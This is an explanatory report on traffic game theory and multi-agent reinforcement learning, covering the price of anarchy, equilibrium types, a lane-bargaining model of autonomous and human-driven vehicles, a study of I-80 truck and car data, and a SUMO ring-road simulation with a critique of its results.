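# Can reward design alone make self-interested learning agents share a road efficiently? Evidence from traffic simulations

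## What would count as cooperation among self-interested agents on a shared road?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning where several computer programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. Road traffic is one of its test beds, because road space is limited and vehicles using it can slow each other down. Researchers use simulated roads to find out whether vehicles that each pursue their own reward learn to share the space well or get in each other's way. In most of these simulations, the autonomous vehicles (AVs) learn, while the "human-driven" vehicles (HVs) around them are controlled by fixed behavioural rules rather than by people. Economists and traffic engineers studied the same conflict between private and common interest long before driving software existed, and they developed the standards used to judge the simulations.

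### A commuter who learns

In reinforcement learning, a commuter who chooses each morning between two routes is an agent. The state is the situation in which the agent chooses, for instance the hour and the traffic so far, and the action is the route. After the trip the agent receives a reward, a single number that it tries to maximise over time. The natural reward here is the negative of the travel time. The policy is the rule that links each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way. One simulated day is one round of learning, and each autonomous vehicle observes its own departure time and how many earlier vehicles took each route.

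Some choices affect more than the next reward. A lane change may lose a second now and save ten later. The agent therefore maximises the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards.

In Q-learning, an agent learns a policy from experience. It estimates the value of each action and, after every trip, corrects the estimate for the action it took by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. If a commuter expects the main road to take 30 minutes, the trip takes 40, and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 31 minutes. This is the whole update when each day involves a single choice. On most days the agent takes the route with the best estimate, but on a small share of days it picks at random to keep learning about the alternative. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) model commuters this way in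 *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* because real commuters seldom know how their choices affect congestion and rely on repeated experience.

When every commuter learns at once, the simplest arrangement is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards and treats all the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn. A side street that took 20 minutes when few people knew about it takes 35 once others have discovered it, so an estimate that was correct last month is now wrong, even though the road itself is the same. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates it with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays Rock, but only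 until the opponent learns to play something else.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment is guaranteed to succeed if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer explain in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that these conditions are usually not enough with many learners. The known guarantees for that case cover restricted games, some as small as two agents with two actions each. An equilibrium is therefore a prediction about how learning agents will behave, and experiments have to check it.

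### Equilibrium and efficiency

In this report, a self-interested agent is one whose reward depends only on its own outcome, such as its speed or travel time. The term describes how the reward is calculated, not the agent's motives.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Formally, a joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies, which are held fixed. In route choice, the corresponding concept is the user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium. No driver can arrive sooner by switching routes, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is faster.

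An equilibrium is not necessarily efficient. The system optimum is the assignment of vehicles that minimises total travel time. An equilibrium can differ from it because of external cost, the delay that a driver's choice imposes on others and that the driver's own reward leaves out. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum, so a value of 1 means that selfish choice adds no travel time. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces recognition of this inefficiency back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. It credits the ratio to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999 and the name to Papadimitriou in 2001.

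The Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, is a stricter standard than total travel time. A plan that saves a city a thousand hours can still fail this standard if it makes a few drivers' trips longer.

### Pigou's two roads

In Pigou's example, two roads lead from home to work. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so the trip is nearly instant when the road is empty and takes an hour when everyone uses it.

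The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it, x equals 1, and everyone travels for 1 hour. This is the only equilibrium. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech prove this by noting that if anyone were on the wide road, the narrow road would take less than an hour, so drivers on the wide road would save time by switching.

For the optimum, write down the average travel time when a fraction x takes the narrow road:

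x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

The expression is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes, the other half need an hour, and the average is 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

External cost accounts for the whole difference. If all 1,000 drivers take the narrow road, each adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to every other driver's trip, which comes to about an hour in total. A driver who considers only their own trip finds that both roads take 1 hour. Counting everyone's time, a trip on the narrow road takes up about 2 hours, compared with 1 hour on the other road.

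In this example the optimum is also a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, since half the drivers save 30 minutes and the other half lose nothing. It isn't stable, because any driver on the wide road could halve the trip by switching. Nor is the optimum always a Pareto improvement. If the wide road takes an hour and a half, everyone at equilibrium still uses the narrow road and travels for an hour. The system optimum now sends a quarter of the drivers to the wide road, which lowers the average to about 56 minutes. A planner would call this efficient, but the drivers on the wide road probably wouldn't call it cooperation, because they travel half an hour longer than before.

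### How far the 4/3 bound reaches

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that Pigou's ratio is the worst case for any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic (ax + b, with a and b not negative). Total travel time under selfish routing in these networks is at most 4/3 of the optimum, regardless of their size or layout. Braess's network, in which an added road slows everyone down, also reaches 4/3.

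The loss can be far larger when delay rises steeply near capacity than when it rises linearly. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) shows this by replacing x on the narrow road with a high power of x. Everyone still takes that road and spends an hour on it, but diverting a tiny fraction of the drivers would make the trip almost instant for the rest. As the power increases, the optimum approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. For the fourth power, the general formula in Sakos's *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (2025) gives a worst case of about 2.15. The ratio in real cities may be well below such figures. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an estimate for Singapore between 1.11 and 1.22, which is itself an upper bound on the city's price of anarchy.

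The theorem also assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, which makes the total delay the same in all equilibria of a network. Simulations with a few dozen vehicles don't meet this assumption. In Sakos's finite version of Pigou's roads, ten drivers choose between a narrow road that takes as many minutes as it has users and a wide road that always takes 10. All ten on the narrow road is an equilibrium, with a total delay of 100 minutes. Nine on the narrow road and one on the wide road is also an equilibrium, with a total of 91, because the lone driver would need 10 minutes either way. The lowest possible total is 75. For finite games with linear delays, the worst possible ratio of equilibrium to optimal total delay rises from 4/3 to 5/2.

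Near-equilibria complicate matters further because learning agents rarely reach an exact equilibrium. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, string ten copies of Pigou's roads in a row. At equilibrium every driver takes the narrow road ten times and travels for 10 hours. Suppose instead that each driver takes the wide road exactly once, with a tenth of the drivers doing so in each copy. Each narrow road then carries nine tenths of the traffic, and the trip takes 9.1 hours. A driver who stayed on narrow roads throughout would need 9.0 hours. Everyone's travel time is therefore within about 1 per cent of the fastest available and 9 per cent less than at equilibrium. Agents that cannot detect such a small advantage from switching could keep driving this way and look cooperative when their learning is merely imprecise.

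### Three kinds of game

What a reward for one's own outcome can achieve depends on which equilibria the game has. Three cases cover most of the ground.

**Case A. The only equilibrium is efficient.** Private and common interests coincide. Michailidis and colleagues computed the equilibrium for a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro with 200 commuters and found a total cost of 9,700, exactly the system optimum. In such a game, a reward based on each agent's own travel time is enough, provided that learning finds the equilibrium. A good result is evidence about the learning algorithm but little evidence about cooperation, because no agent had a reason to act against the common interest.

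**Case B: there are several equilibria, and one is better for all.** The textbook model is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues explain why independent learners can end up in the worse one. Early in training, the agents act almost at random. Against a partner who picks each prey half the time, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 2.5. The stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time. Each agent therefore learns to avoid the stag, which gives the other more reason to avoid it too.

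Psarou and colleagues built a traffic game with 22 drivers and two routes, a short one without priority and a longer one with priority. All drivers taking the short route is both an equilibrium and the system optimum. They are also in equilibrium if they all take the long route, but every driver is then worse off. In such a game, rewarding each agent for its own outcome can keep the agents at the optimum once they reach it. Whether they reach it depends on where they start, how they explore and how fast they learn, though a small change to the reward may be enough to lead them to it.

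**In Case C, the only equilibrium is inefficient.** Pigou's roads and the Prisoner's Dilemma are both examples. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The better an agent becomes at maximising a reward for its own outcome, the more reliably it abandons the efficient arrangement. If simulated agents with such a reward do well in such a game, something else must explain it. They may not have finished learning, or the game may not be the one the researchers intended.

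Some games fit none of the three. In Chicken, two drivers on a collision course each want the other to give way. Each driver prefers a different equilibrium, so there is none that both would pick. Merging traffic can resemble this.

Repetition can also move a game from one case to another. According to the folk theorems of game theory, when the same agents meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent can threaten to punish the other for defecting. These results probably help little on a busy road, because punishment requires agents to recognise a defector and remember the offence, and an independent learner in a stream of anonymous vehicles can do neither.

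A workable test for cooperation among self-interested agents looks at outcomes, because agents that maximise their own reward neither give something up nor act together on purpose, as the everyday meaning of the word requires. The test has two conditions. The outcome should be a Pareto improvement on a stated baseline, such as a worse equilibrium or the traffic before the agents learned anything. It should also persist as the agents keep learning, with each free to deviate. Case B is the case where a purely selfish reward can pass this test and the pass is informative. The choice of baseline needs scrutiny, since nearly any traffic looks cooperative compared with a sufficiently bad alternative.

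### What "reward design alone" means

A designer who wants better traffic and may change nothing except the reward has four kinds to choose from.

| Kind of reward | Example for one driver | Does it register the delay to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Own outcome only | Minus own travel time | No |
| Own outcome plus a penalty on one's own conduct | Minus own travel time, minus a fixed amount per lane change | Only by way of a rule of thumb |
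| Own outcome plus the effect on others | Minus own travel time, minus the delay caused to others | Yes, directly |
| Own outcome net of a toll set by an authority | Minus own travel time, minus the charge for the road | Yes, if the authority sets the charge correctly |

An agent with a conduct penalty is still self-interested in a loose sense, because its reward doesn't include anyone else's outcome, but an agent whose reward counts the delay to others is not self-interested even in that sense. In the extreme case, every agent receives the same reward, based on the performance of the whole group. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that a shared reward removes the conflict of interest, but an agent may receive credit for a gain that another agent produced and so learn the wrong behavior. As the number of agents grows, the shared reward gives less information about each agent's contribution.

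A penalty and a toll can change an agent's reward by the same amount. On Pigou's roads, subtracting half an hour from the reward of everyone who takes the narrow road would split the traffic equally, whether the manufacturer wrote the penalty into the software or the city charged an equivalent toll. The two differ in who sets the charge and who can remove it. In the model in *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019), each agent has an intrinsic reward, such as a short commute, that no outsider can alter, and a separate incentive designer with its own objective adds a second term.

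Mguni and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping, a common technique in which a term added to the reward encourages progress towards promising states, doesn't change the set of equilibria. In case C it therefore can't improve efficiency, since the only equilibrium is still the bad one. In case B it might still help by changing which equilibrium the agents find.

Reward design "alone" excludes three other remedies. The agents do not communicate, so they cannot announce a lane change or agree on how to split routes. They make no side payments, in which drivers who gain compensate drivers who lose. A toll is not a side payment, because it goes to the authority. No central controller chooses the agents' actions. Any of these remedies might work better than a well-designed reward, but a success would then be weak evidence about the reward itself.

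Even with those limits, two separate questions remain. The technical question is whether some reward would lead independent learners to an efficient outcome. The other is whether a designer who looks after only its own vehicles or customers would have an incentive to choose that reward. Readers can easily mistake a paper's answer to the technical question for an answer to both.

Suppose every car on Pigou's roads counts the delay it causes, and the traffic splits equally. A manufacturer then sells a car that counts only its owner's time. That car always takes the narrow road and arrives in 30 minutes, while half of the other cars take an hour. Buyers notice, other manufacturers follow, and the average travel time returns to an hour. The manufacturers' choice of reward is now a game with the same inefficient equilibrium as the choice of road. A company that runs a large fleet has somewhat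 more reason to count the delay its cars cause, because part of it falls on its other cars. In cases A and B the conflict need not arise, since at the good equilibrium no manufacturer gains by making its car act differently. A toll changes the manufacturer's calculation even in case C, because the car's owner has to pay it, but it requires an authority that knows roughly how much delay each trip causes and has the power to charge for it.

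## What does game theory predict when two kinds of vehicle share lanes?

A driver on a motorway chooses lanes rather than routes, and how much that choice slows others depends partly on which vehicles follow which. AVs that communicate may follow each other more closely than they follow HVs, so the same vehicles can take up more or less road depending on their order. Li, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory*, treated this as a game between two players, one for each class of vehicle. In one type of Nash equilibrium the classes mix, and in the other they use separate parts of the road. Li and colleagues showed that an efficient equilibrium always exists, meaning one in which neither class could go faster without slowing the other.

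Their game therefore never falls into case C, where the only equilibrium is inefficient. Whether it belongs to case A or case B depends on how closely vehicles of each class follow one another.

### Bidding for road width

Each class bids for a share of the road's width, a number between 0 and 1, and wants to travel as fast as possible. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, give the payoff rule. If the two bids add up to 1 or less, each class gets the width it asked for and travels separately. If they add up to more than 1, there is no agreement, and the classes mix across the whole road at a single speed. The separated traffic is called two-pipe and the mixed traffic one-pipe. The payoff of class i is its speed:

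Uᵢ = uᵢ(ρᵢ / pᵢ) if p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

Uᵢ = u* if p₁ + p₂ > 1

Here pᵢ is the bid of class i and ρᵢ is its density, the number of its vehicles per kilometre of lane, averaged over all lanes. Dividing density by road share gives the density inside that share. For example, if a class averages 10 vehicles per kilometre but uses only half the road's width, its density in that half is 20. The function uᵢ gives the speed of class i at a given density when it shares space only with vehicles of its own class. This speed falls as density rises.

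The speed of mixed traffic, u*, is the one-pipe speed. A class can always get u* by asking for so much that the bids clash, so it has no reason to accept a separate share of the road that makes it slower than that. The smallest share worth accepting is the minimum road share:

pᵢ* = ρᵢ / uᵢ⁻¹(u*)

The inverse function uᵢ⁻¹(u*) is the density at which class i, on its own, would travel at u*. Suppose HVs alone would travel at u* with 33 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and the road carries 18 HVs per kilometre of lane. The HVs then need 18/33 of the road's width, or about 54 per cent, to travel as fast as they do in mixed traffic.

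Whatever remains after both classes have taken their minimum is the cooperation surplus, s = 1 − p₁* − p₂*. A split factor λ between 0 and 1 describes who gets it:

p₁ = p₁* + λs and p₂ = p₂* + (1 − λ)s

When λ = 1, the first class gets the entire surplus and the second travels no faster than in mixed traffic. Both classes travel faster than that when λ is strictly between 0 and 1. Li, Chen and Zhang use the term "collective rationality" for self-interested classes reaching such an equilibrium.

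### Where the spare room comes from

Separating the classes saves space only if a vehicle's following distance depends on the class of the vehicle ahead, a property called type sensitivity.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, use the game as a benchmark for a simulation with learning AVs. In the simulation, HVs keep a minimum time headway of 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. AVs keep 1.25 seconds behind an HV and 1.0 second behind another AV, on the grounds that AVs can communicate. These headways are largely assumptions, because data on how current AVs follow other vehicles are lacking.

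The game represents the same idea with four scaling parameters. a₁ applies to an HV behind another HV, a₂ to an HV behind an AV, b₁ to an AV behind an HV, and b₂ to an AV behind another AV. A value of 1 means normal spacing at a given speed, and a lower value means longer spacing. Chen and colleagues set a₁ = a₂ = 1, b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 1, so an AV takes up 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much road behind an HV as behind an AV.

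The one-pipe speed is the speed at which the spacings in randomly mixed traffic exactly fill the road. Let f₁ be the HVs' share of all vehicles and f₂ the AVs' share. In a random order, a fraction f₁ of each class follows an HV and a fraction f₂ follows an AV. The equation for u* can then be written in terms of the minimum road shares:

p₁*(f₁/a₁ + f₂/a₂) + p₂*(f₁/b₁ + f₂/b₂) = 1

With the values above, the first bracket equals 1, because f₁ + f₂ = 1. The second equals 1.25f₁ + f₂, or 1 + 0.25f₁. Therefore

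p₁* + p₂* + 0.25 f₁ p₂* = 1, and s = 0.25 f₁ p₂*

The surplus is the extra road that AVs use because some of them are stuck behind HVs. If b₁ were 1, the factor 0.25 would become 0, and so would the surplus.

Invented numbers, not results from any of the papers, can illustrate the formula and give a sense of scale. In this example, half the vehicles are AVs and mixed traffic moves at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour. A stationary vehicle takes up 7.5 metres, including the gap in front. At that speed, an HV with a headway of 1.5 seconds takes up 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. An AV takes up 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 metres behind another AV and 1.25 times that, about 28.1 metres, behind an HV.

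In mixed traffic, half the AVs follow HVs, so the average AV takes up 25.3 metres, and the average over both classes is 27.7 metres. Once the classes separate, every AV follows another AV, and the average over both classes drops to 26.25 metres. This saves 1.4 metres per vehicle, or 5.1 per cent of the road, which matches the formula. With 25 per cent AVs, the surplus is only 3.6 per cent because few vehicles can benefit from the separation. It is 4.1 per cent with 75 per cent AVs, since most of them already follow other AVs in mixed traffic.

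Even these small figures may be too high for the headways that Chen and colleagues assume. Those headways, 1.0 and 1.25 seconds, have a ratio of 0.8, but the scaling parameter increases the whole spacing, including the vehicle's length, while a longer headway increases only the part that depends on speed. With a headway of 1.25 seconds, an AV behind an HV would take up 26.25 metres instead of 28.1, and the surplus on the half-and-half road would be about 3.4 per cent.

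### Why mixing remains an equilibrium

On the half-and-half road, HVs need 54.2 per cent of the width and AVs need 40.7 per cent. If they split the remaining width equally, HVs travel at about 15.9 metres per second and AVs at 16.4, compared with 15 in mixed traffic. Neither class then gains by changing its bid, because a higher bid would conflict with the other class's bid and return everyone to 15, and a lower one would leave the class less space. The same is true of every split that uses the whole road and gives each class at least its minimum.

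Now suppose that both classes bid for 70 per cent of the road. The bids are incompatible, so traffic mixes. Either class could end the mixing on its own only by cutting its bid to the remaining 30 per cent, which would slow AVs to about 9 metres per second or HVs to about 6. A smaller cut would change nothing. Mixing is therefore also an equilibrium, although both classes would be faster apart. It holds whenever each class claims so much that the other would have to accept less than its minimum.

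A positive surplus therefore puts the game in case B, where there are several equilibria and some are better for both classes than others. If the surplus is zero or negative, separation can't make either class faster without slowing the other, so mixing is already efficient and the game is in case A.

The worse equilibrium is less risky to leave here than in the Stag Hunt, where a hunter who tries for the stag alone goes hungry. A class that lowers its bid, but not below its minimum road share, risks nothing, because at worst traffic stays mixed at the same speed. But it also gains nothing until the other class lowers its bid too, so a player that repeats whatever has worked best so far gets no signal to continue. The game also resembles Chicken, because the classes disagree about which of the better equilibria they want. Any surplus that one class receives is lost to the other.

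Li and colleagues propose a speed policy that guarantees an efficient equilibrium in all traffic conditions. The policy would be redundant if the pursuit of speed always led to one. This point is easy to miss in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, which prints the payoff rule with the minimum shares p₁* and p₂* instead of the bids. Read literally, the printed rule makes a positive surplus sufficient for separation. With the bids, a positive surplus is necessary but not sufficient, as Chen and colleagues also describe it in their paper on real traffic.

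In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight language model from Google, played a related bargaining game. One represented the AVs and the other the HVs, and they exchanged claims on the road for up to five rounds. They reached agreement once their claims fitted on the road together. When both were instructed to get as much road as possible, they agreed in 31.85 per cent of 135 trials, and in only one of the 15 trials where the two classes had equal densities. When both were instructed to seek a fair division, they agreed in 99.26 per cent, though they often left part of the road unclaimed.

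Two players can evidently fail to reach a deal even when one is possible. But the experiment is weak evidence about traffic, because the aggressive agents wanted width rather than speed, and a failed negotiation led to the road being divided in proportion to density rather than to mixing. In the original game, a class has no reason to hold out for road that would not make it faster.

### What whole lanes do to the prediction

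The game lets the classes divide the road at any point, as if it were a strip of cloth. A real road has lanes. On a three-lane version of the invented road, with mixed traffic again moving at 15 metres per second, the minimum shares translate into these numbers:

| AVs in traffic | Lanes HVs need | Lanes AVs need | Surplus in lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
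| 75% | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.12 |

The two classes can use separate lanes without either going slower than in mixed traffic only when 75 per cent of vehicles are AVs, with HVs in one lane and AVs in two. HVs then speed up to about 17.6 metres per second and receive 93 per cent of the surplus, while AVs reach only 15.1. At 50 per cent AVs, giving the HVs two lanes would crowd the AVs into one and slow them to about 11 metres per second. At 25 per cent, the HVs would slow to about 12 because they would have to give up a third of the road to AVs, which need less than a fifth of it.

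In all three cases the surplus is less than a sixth of a lane, so it can't compensate a class for losing even a small part of a lane to rounding. Strict separation by lane would therefore be an equilibrium for some mixes of traffic but not others, and a small change in the number of AVs could determine whether it is one.

Vehicles can also save some of the space without separate lanes. If AVs in a shared lane travel in groups of ten, only the first in each group follows an HV. On the half-and-half road, one AV in ten then keeps the longer distance instead of five in ten, which saves four fifths of the extra space. Chen and colleagues point out that the original game leaves out this kind of grouping. Grouping makes the efficient outcome more attainable than a comparison of whole lanes suggests, but the game has payoffs only for fully mixed and fully separate traffic, not for the range between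 them.

### Cars and trucks on Interstate 80

Chen and colleagues looked for the separated equilibrium in real traffic with only human drivers, treating cars as one class and trucks as the other. The data, published in 2006 by the US Federal Highway Administration's NGSIM programme, trace individual vehicles on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, during 45 minutes of mostly congested afternoon traffic.

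Chen and colleagues used only the middle three of the six lanes, where drivers came closest to the model's assumption that people choose a lane to go faster. The leftmost lane was reserved for vehicles with several occupants. Drivers in the two rightmost lanes often changed lanes to enter or leave the motorway, and the law required some slow vehicles to stay in those two lanes.

To measure type sensitivity, Chen and colleagues first selected 1,907 pairs of vehicles in which one followed the other for at least a minute, and fitted curves relating speed to density. Cars stayed much farther behind trucks than behind other cars, with a scaling parameter of 0.45. Trucks followed cars more closely than they followed other trucks, with a parameter of 2.60. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because truck drivers sit higher and can see past a car.

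They then took a snapshot of the road every half second, counted the vehicles of each class, averaged their speeds and calculated the one-pipe speed that the model predicts for that mixture. A snapshot counted as cooperation if the surplus was positive, neither class was slower than the predicted speed and at least one was faster. In total, 13.83 per cent of snapshots met these conditions. The calculated surplus averaged 0.15 in those snapshots and 0.11 in snapshots classified as mixed. Chen and colleagues estimate that cooperation adds about 330 vehicles per hour to each lane, which is 15 per cent of a typical lane capacity of 2,200 vehicles per hour.

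The test infers that cars and trucks have separated when their speeds exceed a calculated benchmark, rather than checking directly, so errors in the benchmark can look like cooperation. The scaled curves missed the observed speeds by an average of 4.6 miles per hour for cars behind trucks and 6.5 for trucks behind cars. The calculation for all trucks depends on their normal spacing, which comes from only three pairs in which one truck followed another. Both classes could also exceed the benchmark by chance. If their average speeds varied independently around it, and each exceeded it half the time, both would exceed it in 25 per cent of snapshots without any cooperation. Speeds on a real road are not independent in this way, but a rate of 13.83 per cent is hard to interpret without some such comparison.

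The size of the surplus is also difficult to reconcile with the published parameters. When vehicles may be sensitive to type in both classes, and a₁ and b₂ are 1, the one-pipe equation gives

s = f₂ p₁*(1/a₂ − 1) + f₁ p₂*(1/b₁ − 1)

With cars as class 1, the first term is 1.21 times the trucks' share of traffic times p₁*, and p₁* is below 1 whenever there is a surplus. The second term is negative because trucks save space by following cars. Trucks made up 39 of the 1,440 vehicles in the filtered data, or 2.7 per cent, so the surplus should be at most about 3 per cent of the road on average, not 11 to 15. A surplus of 15 per cent would require trucks to make up more than 12 per cent of the traffic. The estimate of 330 vehicles per hour is therefore several times too high, unless the calculation used values other than the printed ones.

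In the snapshots classified as cooperation, Chen and colleagues estimated the split factor by finding the value that best reproduced the observed speeds. Cars received 81 per cent of the surplus and trucks 19 per cent, but cars made up about 96 per cent of the traffic, even with each truck counted as one and a half cars. Relative to their share of traffic, trucks therefore gained nearly six times as much as cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that the size and weight of trucks let them claim space more aggressively. If the surplus is overstated, the estimate of how it was divided is also uncertain.

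The I-80 study reasonably supports one part of the theory, that following distance depends on the vehicle ahead. Its evidence that drivers reach the better equilibrium is much weaker. It also provides little evidence about AVs, whose following distances depend on their software.

### Who is the player?

In this one-shot game, the classes bid once and traffic settles immediately. This kind of equilibrium analysis can identify arrangements that would last, but it cannot show whether vehicles that start out mixed would ever reach them. The model also treats traffic as a continuous fluid, so no individual vehicle has to find a gap before changing lanes, and braking causes no disturbances. Chen and colleagues cite these simplifications as their reason for turning to simulation.

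For agents that each pursue their own reward, a more consequential assumption is that each class of vehicle acts as one player. A single vehicle cannot bid for 40 per cent of a road. An AV that moves in behind an HV leaves a longer gap and takes up space that other vehicles, including other AVs, could use. A player that represents all AVs takes the harm to other AVs into account because their speed is part of its payoff, whereas an AV rewarded only for its own speed ignores it. The game therefore removes part of the externality by assumption.

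Some equilibria between classes would also stop being equilibria if each vehicle chose for itself. When the two classes on the half-and-half road share the surplus equally, traffic moves at 16.4 metres per second in the AVs' part and 15.9 in the HVs' part. An HV driver could go faster by switching to the AVs' part, and the game rules this out only by assuming that HVs act together. The incentive to switch disappears only if both parts move at the same speed, about 16.1 metres per second, which requires HVs to receive 60 per cent of the surplus. The game provides no basis for selecting this split over any other.

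Mehr, Li and Horowitz (2018), in *A Game Theoretic Macroscopic Model of Bypassing at Traffic Diverges*, analysed a lane-choice game in which every vehicle chooses for itself. Each vehicle approaching a fork in the road can move into the correct lane early, or stay in the other lane and cut in just before the fork, which delays the vehicles already waiting there. Mehr and colleagues proved that the game always has an equilibrium and that, under mild assumptions, it has only one. They also showed how a central authority could reduce total delay by choosing lanes for some AVs, so selfish choice doesn't always minimise total delay. Their model contains no type sensitivity, so it doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, but it shows that selfish lane choice at a fork can belong to case C.

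## Do lane-changing agents rewarded for their own speed make traffic better for everyone?

In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen and colleagues tested whether AVs that learn by driving would reach an arrangement that benefits both classes, as the bargaining game allows. They report that a simple reward for speed consistently produces one. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that neither class ended up more than 4 per cent slower than with conventional lane-changing rules. Several features of the simulation other than self-interest could also explain the traffic patterns they saw.

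### The ring road

The simulated road is a three-lane ring 1,000 metres long, so no vehicle enters or leaves. The simulation runs in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle individually. Chen and colleagues combined four traffic densities (25, 40, 55 and 70 vehicles per mile of lane, or about 15 to 43 per kilometre) with three AV shares (25, 50 and 75 per cent), giving 12 scenarios with about 47 to 130 vehicles each. They left out fully congested traffic, where the theory predicts that mixing is more likely to be efficient already.

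All vehicles accelerate and brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. The classes differ in their headways, in their top speeds and in how they choose lanes. HVs follow LC2013, SUMO's built-in set of lane-changing rules. Each AV repeatedly chooses between moving left, moving right and keeping its lane. It observes its own position, speed and lane, as well as the position, speed, lane and class of every vehicle within 100 metres. Its reward is

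Rᵢ = w_speed · uᵢ − w_lanechange · Iᵢ

where uᵢ is the AV's speed and Iᵢ is 1 if it changes lane and 0 otherwise. The two weights determine how much speed a lane change has to gain to be worthwhile. The main text doesn't report their values.

Unlike the commuter with two routes, an AV on this road meets too many situations to keep a separate value estimate for each. Chen and colleagues therefore used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the observation and estimates the value of each action. Theirs has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The program stores past experiences and trains the network on random samples of them, so that a run of similar moments doesn't dominate what it learns.

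Training took 2,000 episodes per scenario. The AVs acted at random at first, and the share of random actions fell towards 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues evaluated each trained network in 10 runs of 1,200 seconds, with random seeds not used in training. In the baseline, AVs have the same headways and top speeds but change lanes by SUMO's rules. This is a sensible comparison because only the lane-changing method differs.

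The rewards level off after about 1,500 episodes, which Chen and colleagues treat as convergence, but the shrinking learning rate may be part of the reason. The rate starts at 0.001 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each reduction. If the reductions come once per episode, which is not stated in the main text, the rate falls below 1 per cent of its starting value within 500 episodes. After that, the network would barely change even if a better policy existed, though rewards could keep rising for a while because the AVs made fewer random moves.

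### A pass with a 4 per cent allowance

Chen and colleagues sampled the 600 seconds after traffic reached equilibrium. They rescaled speeds and spacings to an average of 1 and treated traffic as being in equilibrium once the standard deviation had stayed below 0.2 for speeds and 0.35 for spacings for at least 20 seconds.

These criteria identify steady traffic, which is not the same as a Nash equilibrium. The study doesn't check whether any vehicle could gain by driving differently.

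A scenario passes the main test if neither class's average speed is lower than in the baseline. Chen and colleagues call such an outcome Pareto-efficient, but Pareto efficiency is a stricter standard, because the test compares traffic with only one alternative. *Fostering Collective Rationality Among Self-Interested Agents*, a University of Washington page about the project that funded the work, sets a still higher standard, defining collective rationality as decisions that "maximize overall, shared benefits".

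Some scenarios fail even the test against the baseline unless the test allows some loss of speed. HVs pass in all 12 scenarios with an allowance of 1 per cent, which Chen and colleagues translate into a loss of up to 0.15 miles per hour. Both classes pass in every scenario only if the allowance is raised to 4 per cent, or up to 1.5 miles per hour.

The printed formula for this allowance is wrong. It requires speed under the learned policy to be at least τ times the baseline speed, so τ = 0 would allow a standstill and τ = 0.04 would require only 4 per cent of the baseline speed. But the paper describes τ = 0 as the strictest case, and its discussion of the results shows that the intended requirement is clearly at least (1 − τ) times the baseline speed.

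The AVs need the larger allowance. In at least one scenario, AVs trained to drive fast were more than 1 per cent slower than the same AVs following SUMO's rules. The lane-change penalty may have led them to pass up chances to overtake, or training may not have found the best policy. The AVs may also have slowed one another, as agents do in case C, where the only equilibrium is inefficient. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

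Chen and colleagues attribute the 4 per cent loss to slight irregularities that the learned control introduces on a closed ring, and consider it an acceptable trade-off. Whether the loss is small depends on how much speed there was to gain. The headways in the simulation give a rough estimate of that potential gain when traffic is dense enough that every vehicle drives at its minimum headway. Each vehicle then takes up a fixed length plus its headway multiplied by its speed. The density fixes the average space per vehicle, so if all vehicles travel at the same speed, that speed is inversely proportional to the average headway.

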